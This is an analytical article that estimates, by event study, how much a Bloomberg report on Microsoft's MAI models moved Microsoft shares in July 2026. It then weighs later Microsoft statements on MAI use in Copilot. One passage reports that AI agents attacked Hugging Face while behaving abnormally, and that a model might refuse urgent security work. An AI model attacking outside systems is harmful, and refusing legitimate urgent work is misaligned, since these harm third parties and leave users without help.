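Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They work out how the share would have been expected to move that day, given what the market did, and subtract that from the actual move. The difference is the abnormal return:

**abnormal return = the share's return − the return expected from the market's move**

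The expected return depends on the share's beta, which measures how far it usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Google Finance gave Microsoft a beta of 1.11 in late September 2026. Event studies normally estimate beta from the months before the event, but using the later figure makes little difference here because the market moved so little.

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 0.45% on 7 July, according to Barchart's *stock indexes fall as chip stocks sink and crude soars*. Microsoft's expected return was therefore 1.11 × −0.45%, or about −0.5%. If the shares actually rose 1.75%, the abnormal return was:

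1.75% − (−0.5%) = 2.25%

Microsoft's shares rose 2% while the market fell, so they outperformed the market by 2.5 percentage points.

The choice of benchmark matters a great deal, though. The Nasdaq 100, which has far more technology companies, fell 1.77%. Barchart names nine software companies that rose that day, from Workday (more than 4%) to Palantir and Adobe (more than 1% each). Using the lowest figure consistent with each description gives an average gain of 2.3%. The table assumes that, without the report, Microsoft would have matched the Nasdaq 100 or the software group exactly.

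| Benchmark | Its move on 7 July | Expected move for Microsoft | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.45% | −0.5% | +2.25% to +2.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.77% | −1.8% | +3.5% to +3.8% |
| Nine software companies | At least +2.3% | +2.3% | −0.6% to −0.3% |

Microsoft's shares did much better than the Nasdaq 100 that day, but slightly worse than the other software companies Barchart listed. Barchart was listing notable gainers, so a full index of software shares might have risen less. The comparison with the Nasdaq 100 makes Microsoft look better than it should, because that index fell largely because of chip makers.

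### Was a 2% rise unusual?

Share prices move even without news, so an event study also compares the abnormal return with the share's usual daily movements. StatMuse lists Microsoft's closing prices from 14 May to 18 June 2026, a period with 24 daily changes. The shares moved by an average of 1.8% a day, up or down, and by at least 1.75% on 11 of the 24 days.

The standard deviation of the daily changes, which measures how widely they spread, was about 2.3%. By convention, researchers treat an abnormal return as distinguishable from chance when it is about twice the standard deviation, or roughly 4.6% here. Microsoft's abnormal return against the S&P 500 was about half that.

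Microsoft's shares were volatile during these five weeks, so a 2% rise stands out less than it would in a calmer period. They were not much steadier by July, rising 3% on 1 July and 1.6% on 2 July.

In the same price list, Microsoft's shares fell 4.2% on 2 June, the day it launched the MAI models at Build, and another 3.2% the next day. They had climbed nearly 12% in the previous three sessions, so some investors may have been taking profits. Still, if investors were eager to reward Microsoft for building its own models, the launch was a much stronger reason to buy than a weekly prompt count five weeks later.

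### The move from chips into software

The main news in technology shares on 7 July came from South Korea. Samsung, the largest maker of memory chips, reported a 19-fold rise in profit, but its shares fell more than 8% because investors had hoped for more. In the US, Intel lost more than 9%, and a fund that tracks the semiconductor industry lost more than 4%. Barchart reported that investors were moving money into other sectors, including software.

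Investors had begun shifting into software stocks before Bloomberg's story. The Next Web (2026) described the shift on 3 July as "a repricing of where the returns will come from" within AI, with software companies such as ServiceNow and Snowflake ahead of the chip makers. On 1 July, Microsoft gained 3% while the main indexes fell. The Motley Fool's *Why Microsoft Stock Surged Today* (2026) attributed the gain to this shift and to a five-year AI deal between Microsoft and Haleon, a consumer health company.

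In four sessions running, Microsoft's shares went the opposite way from the Nasdaq. (The figures for the first three days are for the broader Nasdaq Composite.)

| Date | Microsoft | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | News about Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | +3% | −0.2% | −0.7% | Haleon deal |
| 2 July | +1.6% | 0% | −0.9% | Report of a planned overhaul of its AI app |
| 6 July | −1% | +0.7% | +1.1% | 4,800 job cuts |
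| 7 July | +1.75% to +2% | −0.45% | −1.77% (Nasdaq 100) | Bloomberg's report on MAI |

Four days are too few to establish a rule, and there was some Microsoft news on each of them. But someone who had watched the previous three sessions, and knew nothing about 7 July except that chip shares slumped, would have guessed that Microsoft went up.

### Other news about Microsoft

Other news about Microsoft could also have moved the shares. The bank BMO raised its price target, the price its analysts expect the shares to reach, to $515 on 7 July, according to Webull's *Microsoft Made a Lot of Headlines Last Week*. Analysts' targets can affect a share's price, though Webull doesn't give BMO's previous target or the time of the change. A day earlier, another firm, Wolfe Research, had lowered its target to $525.

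Some of Tuesday's rise may have been a recovery from Monday's fall. Microsoft had announced on 6 July that it would cut about 4,800 jobs. The Standard's *SP 500 Nasdaq close sharply higher as Broadcom rallies* (2026) quoted the fund manager Thomas Hayes, who thought investors took the cuts as a sign that the company "can't afford all of its CapEx", meaning its spending on data centres and equipment. Buyers who thought the market had overreacted could have returned on Tuesday morning, before Bloomberg's report came out.

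Investors were also still absorbing a plan to merge Microsoft's consumer and business Copilot apps. *Stock Market Update* mentioned a report of an overhaul on 2 July, and Deep News' *Microsoft Shifts Focus to In-House AI Development for Cost Savings* gave details from an internal memo by Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot. He planned to drop little-used features and charge extra for the advanced ones. Microsoft had also just announced a $2.5 billion consulting unit to help customers install AI systems. Deep News noted that the shares had lost nearly 20% since the start of the year, so any good news could have prompted a recovery.

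Hayes's explanation also gives the best reason to think that Bloomberg's report had some effect. If investors were worried that Microsoft was spending too much on AI for too little return, a story about cheaper models would have reassured them that Tuesday, even if most of its contents were a month old.

### Could the savings be worth $50 billion?

Google Finance lists 7.43 billion Microsoft shares. At about $387 each, the company was worth roughly $2.87 trillion on the evening of 6 July, so a rise of 1.75% to 2% added between $50 billion and $57 billion.

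The direct saving from the prompts Bloomberg described was tiny compared with $50 billion. At 5 cents a prompt, it came to at most $260,000 a year and would take over 190,000 years to reach that sum. If every prompt were a long Excel task, it would still take 12,000 years.

Investors value a company on all the profit they expect it to make in future, not just one year's savings. Microsoft's share price on 6 July was about 21.5 times its annual earnings per share, using the earnings figure that Google Finance showed in September. At that ratio, an extra $50 billion of market value corresponds to about $2.3 billion in extra annual profit after tax.

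That is about ten times what Microsoft would save if its models answered every Excel and Outlook prompt at the same 5 cents each, and more than the $2 billion a year that Microsoft was reportedly on track by October to pay for Claude in Copilot. To justify the whole rise, investors would have had to take the report as evidence of much larger benefits, such as lower costs across all of Microsoft's AI products and a stronger position when the OpenAI licence ends in 2032.

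Investors could reasonably have hoped for that, but the report would also have had to make them think it was more likely. Suppose that complete success with its own models would add $10 billion a year (an invented figure) to Microsoft's profit, worth about $215 billion at the same ratio. To add $50 billion to Microsoft's market value, the report would have had to raise investors' estimate of the chance of success by 23 percentage points, say from 30% to 53%. That is a lot to conclude from one unnamed person's account of a small number of prompts, especially when Suleyman had already announced the Excel model and the aim of cutting costs.

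Microsoft's shares soon lost the gain. Webull showed them at $379.00 during trading on 14 July, below their price before Bloomberg's report. The rise on 7 July may have been an overreaction to the headline, but plenty of other news could have pushed the shares down that week, so the later fall is only weak evidence of an overreaction.

### How 30 July was different

Microsoft's shares rose much further on 30 July, the day after it published its quarterly results. They closed at $451.10, up $60.56 or 15.51%, according to *Stock Market Update*. Some reports from that day give different figures because they were written during trading. *Microsoft stock rallies 14% on growth prospects* (Bowman, 2026) gives 14% in its headline and 8% in its text, and *Microsoft's stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008* (Gerut, 2026) gives a rise of as much as 17%.

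The S&P 500 rose about 1.7%, so Microsoft's expected return was around 1.8% and its abnormal return was nearly 14%. The event-study result is clear this time, because that abnormal return is about six times the standard deviation of Microsoft's daily moves in May and June, compared with about one standard deviation on 7 July. At the closing price, the rise added about $450 billion to Microsoft's value.

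The timing was much clearer as well. Investors had the results before trading opened on 30 July, and analysts could point to specific numbers that had beaten their forecasts. Gerut's account names several:

- Azure's revenue grew 43%, against the company's own forecast of 39% to 40%. Microsoft forecast 45% for the next quarter, when analysts had expected 41%.
- Microsoft 365 Copilot gained 10 million paid seats in the quarter, and investors had expected about 6 million.
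- Customers' signed contracts for future work came to $678 billion, up from $368 billion a year earlier.
- Stefan Slowinski, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thought Microsoft was on its way to growing revenue faster than its spending on data centres and equipment.

None of the analysts Gerut quotes credited the MAI models, although Nadella had talked about them on the results call. Cheaper models could eventually help with the last item on the list, but the analysts were mostly writing about sales. Other news also affected the market that day. *Stock Market Update* reported that strong results from Lam Research, which makes chip-making equipment, had helped revive AI shares. Some investors took comfort from news that a struggling hedge fund had finished selling its AI investments.

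### Cause, coincidence or both?

Microsoft is part software company and part cloud company with huge data centres, so neither the S&P 500 nor a list of rising software shares is quite the right benchmark for 7 July. An even mix of the two would have gained about 0.9%. That leaves roughly 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points of Microsoft's rise, or $23 billion to $32 billion in market value, for company news and chance. Bloomberg's report would account for only part of that, alongside BMO's new target and any recovery from Monday's fall.

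The rise most plausibly came from both the report and investors' shift into software stocks, with the shift contributing more. It is also quite possible that the report had no effect, because the shift leaves about 1 percentage point unexplained, which is well within Microsoft's normal daily movement. The least supported explanation is that the report caused the whole rise.

Comparing Bloomberg's exact publication time with a record of that day's trades could help settle this. The report very likely moved the price if Microsoft's shares jumped within a few minutes of the headline while Salesforce and ServiceNow stayed flat. If Microsoft had already gained most of its 2% by then, the report didn't cause most of the rise.

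## Did Microsoft's later statements bear the report out?

Microsoft confirmed the Excel part of Bloomberg's story sixteen days after it appeared. Its statements also support the Outlook part, though less directly. By early December 2026, Microsoft had neither confirmed nor disputed the weekly figure, and Copilot still included OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Excel

On 23 July Microsoft AI described an MAI model "live in Excel" and cited feedback from "production traffic", so the Excel prompts in Bloomberg's count probably did not come only from laboratory tests. Some of the users may have been Microsoft's own staff.

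This shows only that the model was live on 23 July, after Bloomberg's story came out on 7 July. But The Stack had reported in early June that some Excel prompts were already going to the tuned model.

Nadella told investors much the same on the results call of 29 July. His statement carries more weight than a blog post because executives can face legal trouble for misleading investors, although "comparable quality" is vague enough to be hard to disprove. He was presumably relying on the same internal data as Microsoft AI, so his remark adds little evidence of how good the model is.

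The July call also supports Bloomberg's account of the motive. Asked about returns on Microsoft's spending, Hood said that "model diversification also is a margin improvement opportunity" (Microsoft's transcript). Nadella gave a reason that isn't in Bloomberg's story, saying that Microsoft can keep its products running on a different model if one supplier's becomes unavailable. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* highlighted this point and noted that he also cited the efficiency of Microsoft's own models.

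In mid-July he had also argued that companies relying on outside AI labs are "paying twice", because they hand over knowledge as well as money, and the labs can use that knowledge to build competing products. ITPro reported the argument in *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’* and wrote that it had found it peculiar at the time, given how closely Microsoft works with OpenAI and Anthropic.

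### Outlook

Microsoft made two statements about Outlook on 23 July that seem at first to conflict. In its Excel post, Microsoft AI wrote that it was "currently extending" its training approach to Copilot Chat, Outlook, PowerPoint and other products. On its own, that suggests Outlook did not yet have an MAI model, even though Bloomberg had reported two weeks earlier that one was answering prompts there.

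Nadella published his own post the same day. According to ITPro, he reported "promising early results" from MAI models, which Microsoft had piloted in GitHub Copilot, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services, with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint to follow. State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026) and a French article on Developpez.com, *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*, likewise group Outlook with GitHub Copilot and Excel.

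These three articles all describe the same post by Nadella, so their agreement shows only that they read it the same way. But Nadella could know what Microsoft was doing in Outlook without relying on Bloomberg's source, so his post is the best evidence that the source was right to include Outlook.

PowerPoint helps to explain the apparent contradiction, because it was on Microsoft AI's list of products still to come even though it already used an MAI model to make images. Nadella told investors six days later how much that model was saving. The list evidently covers products due to get a model specially trained to carry out tasks, whether or not they already used MAI for something else. Outlook could therefore have been on the list while a different MAI model was already summarising email.

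A general-purpose model would be adequate for summarising an email thread, which takes one pass through the text, with no formulas to test or workbook to repair. Microsoft could therefore have tried an existing MAI model in Outlook before training one specially. It has not named the model it used there.

The Outlook prompts may also have come from a small trial. ITPro's word "piloted" suggests this, and a trial would fit both Bloomberg's low figure and Microsoft AI's description of Outlook as unfinished work. The most likely explanation combines a trial with a different model.

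Bloomberg's source may still have been wrong about Outlook. Microsoft can get "early results" without customers' prompts by running a model through practice tasks and scoring its answers. According to State of AI, Microsoft trained MAI models in practice environments based on the tasks customers perform in Excel, Outlook and Copilot. If Nadella meant only results from practice tasks, the source may have confused training on Outlook tasks with use in Outlook, or heard a total for "Office" and assumed it covered both Excel and Outlook.

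There is little later evidence about Outlook. Nadella mentioned it on the July call only to say that people now used Copilot about as often as Outlook and Teams, and he did not mention it in October. An illustration in Parekh's newsletter that month shows a router sending tasks from Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook to OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft AI. But the illustration depicts Copilot as a whole, so the tasks sent to Microsoft AI could all come from Excel.

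### The number of prompts

Microsoft gave investors several figures for its MAI models in July and October, but no volume for Excel or Outlook.

| Product | Call of 29 July | Call of 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | "Millions" of developers had used the MAI coding model | 3 million users in the previous month |
| Security scanning | An MAI model does 90% of the tasks in one system | MAI powers over 40% of scans |
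| PowerPoint | Up to 84% lower GPU costs for images | No MAI figure |
| Excel | Quality comparable to GPT-5.6 on common tasks | No MAI figure |
| Outlook | No MAI figure | No MAI figure |

The GitHub figure supports Bloomberg's statement that MAI use in office work was small. If those 3 million people had sent only one prompt each in the month, they would have sent about 690,000 a week, roughly seven times the top of Bloomberg's range. Excel and Outlook prompts were probably a small share even of the MAI models' own use, unless the number of those prompts had grown a great deal since July.

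The 90% security figure was a share of tasks, not scans. By October the model was involved in over 40% of the scans by what appears to be the same product. That is fast growth for a model about three months old, but much less than someone who remembered only the 90% might have expected.

Nadella used Excel as one of his three main examples in July but left it out in October. Companies choose which figures to give investors, so he would probably have mentioned Excel if an MAI model had been answering 40% of its prompts. But he also had newer models to discuss and limited time, so the omission is only weak evidence that the Excel share was still unimpressive. It is not evidence that Microsoft had withdrawn the model.

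Six analysts asked questions in July and seven in October, but none asked how many Excel or Outlook prompts went to MAI. Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs came closest when she asked in October how Nadella expected the mix of tokens to change among the leading outside models, MAI and customers' own models. He described how customers move among the three but gave no percentages (Microsoft's transcript).

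On the same call, Hood confirmed that Microsoft had not updated its Copilot seat count, but Nadella said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter. At that rate, 50,000 MAI prompts a week in July would have grown to about 75,000 by October even if the models' share of prompts had stayed the same. A later leak of a somewhat higher number would therefore not show that Microsoft was relying more on MAI.

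State of AI's account of Nadella's July post implies far more MAI traffic than Bloomberg reported. According to that account, Microsoft now sends work in its own products to MAI whenever an MAI model matches or beats the alternative. On the day of the post, Microsoft also said that its model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks. If Excel receives 12 million prompts a week, the rough estimate used earlier, and half of them are for those tasks, MAI should have received 6 million prompts a week under that rule, at least 60 times Bloomberg's figure.

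Microsoft could have increased the traffic that much between 7 and 23 July, since it controls the router. More likely, Microsoft was doing this only in some cases, and State of AI described it as a general rule. Microsoft may also want a new model to outperform the current one, not just match it, before moving millions of customers' prompts to it, because a fault that affects one answer in a thousand is hard to detect in a small trial.

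### Did Microsoft replace its partners?

Bloomberg's phrase "starting to replace" is accurate for individual prompts. When the router picks the MAI model for a request that GPT or Claude would have answered, Microsoft has replaced its partner's model for that request. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both still supplying Copilot in December, and customers were getting newer versions of their models.

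Nadella called models "substitutable" and told investors in July that Copilot and GitHub Copilot are built so that "any given model at any given time is swappable". According to State of AI, he set a stricter standard in his post, that a product's test scores should keep improving even after Microsoft removes any one model.

This design makes it easier for Microsoft to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and its own MAI models too. In October Nadella described a customer who starts with a leading model, moves to an open one or to MAI, and then might "go back to the frontier for the next drop" (the next release) for a few months. If Microsoft treats Copilot the same way, Excel prompts that moved to MAI in July could have moved back when OpenAI released a better model.

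He also wants several suppliers for reasons that would remain even if MAI caught up. In July he cited an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents attacked the site while behaving abnormally, according to 凤凰网's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Nadella concluded that "you can't depend on any one model", partly because a model may refuse to help with an urgent security problem. A Copilot that ran only on MAI would have the same weakness.

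Competition between suppliers also helps him. He said in October, speaking about coding agents, that customers should want OpenAI and Anthropic to "compete for your workload, not once a quarter, but for every task".

#### The money on the other side

Microsoft also profits when its partners do well. It held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 agreement. In July 2026 Hood reported a quarterly gain of $3.2 billion on Microsoft's investment in Anthropic, more than the $2 billion a year that Microsoft was reportedly on track to pay for Claude in Copilot. The gain is a rise in the value of Microsoft's holding, so it does not offset the cost of running prompts on Claude.

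In her October question, Borges put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter. That would be about $10 billion of $92.3 billion, much of it presumably payment for cloud computing. Nadella said he was "very thrilled" with OpenAI's progress and that its new models had brought in demand.

These ties give Microsoft good reason not to damage either company, but they do not show which model answers an Excel prompt. Microsoft could own part of OpenAI, sell it computing power and still send every Excel prompt to MAI.

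#### Always a few months behind

In October, Nadella said Microsoft aimed to catch up with each leading model three to six months after it came out, while spending far less on training. This is the strongest evidence that Microsoft wants to go further. If it succeeds, MAI could take over any task that does not need the newest model, which probably includes most spreadsheet and email work.

But the aim also assumes that other companies will keep releasing the leading models. For three to six months after each release, the partner's model would be better, and Microsoft would want to offer it to customers with hard problems. Because OpenAI and Anthropic release new models every few months, a better outside model would nearly always be available.

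Because Copilot is growing, MAI could expand without the partners losing any work. If MAI's share of prompts rose from 0.1% to 10% while the total grew by 50%, the partners' share would fall to 90%, but they would answer about 35% more prompts than before (1.5 × 0.90 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 1.35). With the same growth, they would answer fewer prompts than before only if MAI took more than a third of the total.

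The shift to Microsoft's own models has gone further in some other places. State of AI cites Suleyman's July post as saying that MAI was the default in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, but doesn't specify for which features. Nadella said in October that the consumer goods company Unilever had moved part of an order-handling system to an MAI model trained on records of its own work. Both examples make it more plausible that Microsoft would do the same in Excel, but they don't show that it has.

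### The November models

Microsoft released seven more models on 17 November at Ignite, its annual conference for business customers. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) sets them directly against the partners' models:

| MAI model | Compared with | Claimed performance | Claimed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% of its coding quality | About 40% of the price |
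| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 96% of its performance | 5% of the price |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% of the price |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% of the price |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Better on a security test | Under 2% of the cost per task |

The claims fit the timetable Nadella had given three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 was available in Copilot by 22 September, and about two months later Microsoft was within 4% of it, by Microsoft's own measure, though still slightly behind. For coding, Microsoft compared itself with OpenAI's Sol, not with Astra, the model Nadella had just praised to investors.

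The prices suggest that Anthropic is at greater risk than OpenAI. If 5% of Opus's price and 40% of Sol's are the same amount, Opus costs eight times as much as Sol. The performance figures put Opus only about 2% ahead. A buyer who wants to spend less on Opus could therefore get most of the saving by switching to OpenAI, as Microsoft reportedly did with much of Copilot's work earlier in the year.

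The new coding models went to GitHub first. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that both were generally available there on the day, with the full model for demanding work and the Flash version for everyday coding. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft planned to offer the security model to a small group of customers at first, and the rest of the line-up consists of image and transcription models.

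The launch shows that Microsoft is still investing heavily in its own models, but it provides no direct evidence about Excel or Outlook. MAI Code 2 Flash is the obvious candidate for the next Excel model, because Microsoft built the current one from MAI Code 2 Flash's predecessor. Suleyman told Reuters that models made for particular fields were helping Microsoft catch up with rivals at lower cost. The Excel model was an early example of that approach.

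On the same day, Microsoft released Decision-1.1, which makes quick choices such as how to classify or route a request. Dotson reports that it is built on Google's Gemma 4. It is not part of the MAI family, and Microsoft has not said that Copilot uses it. But Microsoft can evidently also reduce its dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic by adapting a third company's model. Bloomberg's contrast between in-house models and partners leaves out that possibility.

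### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have responded publicly to Bloomberg's report. They had little to gain from replying, since Microsoft is a large customer of Anthropic and a large shareholder in OpenAI, and both companies had already publicly accepted that Microsoft would use other suppliers.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have noticed the change. Where Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers, OpenAI might not see how many Excel prompts they answer. Anthropic would have earned only slightly less. If Claude had been answering all 100,000 prompts at the top of Bloomberg's range at $1 each, Anthropic would have lost $100,000 a week, or about $5 million a year. That is about 1% of the $500 million a year that Microsoft was reportedly on pace in January to spend.
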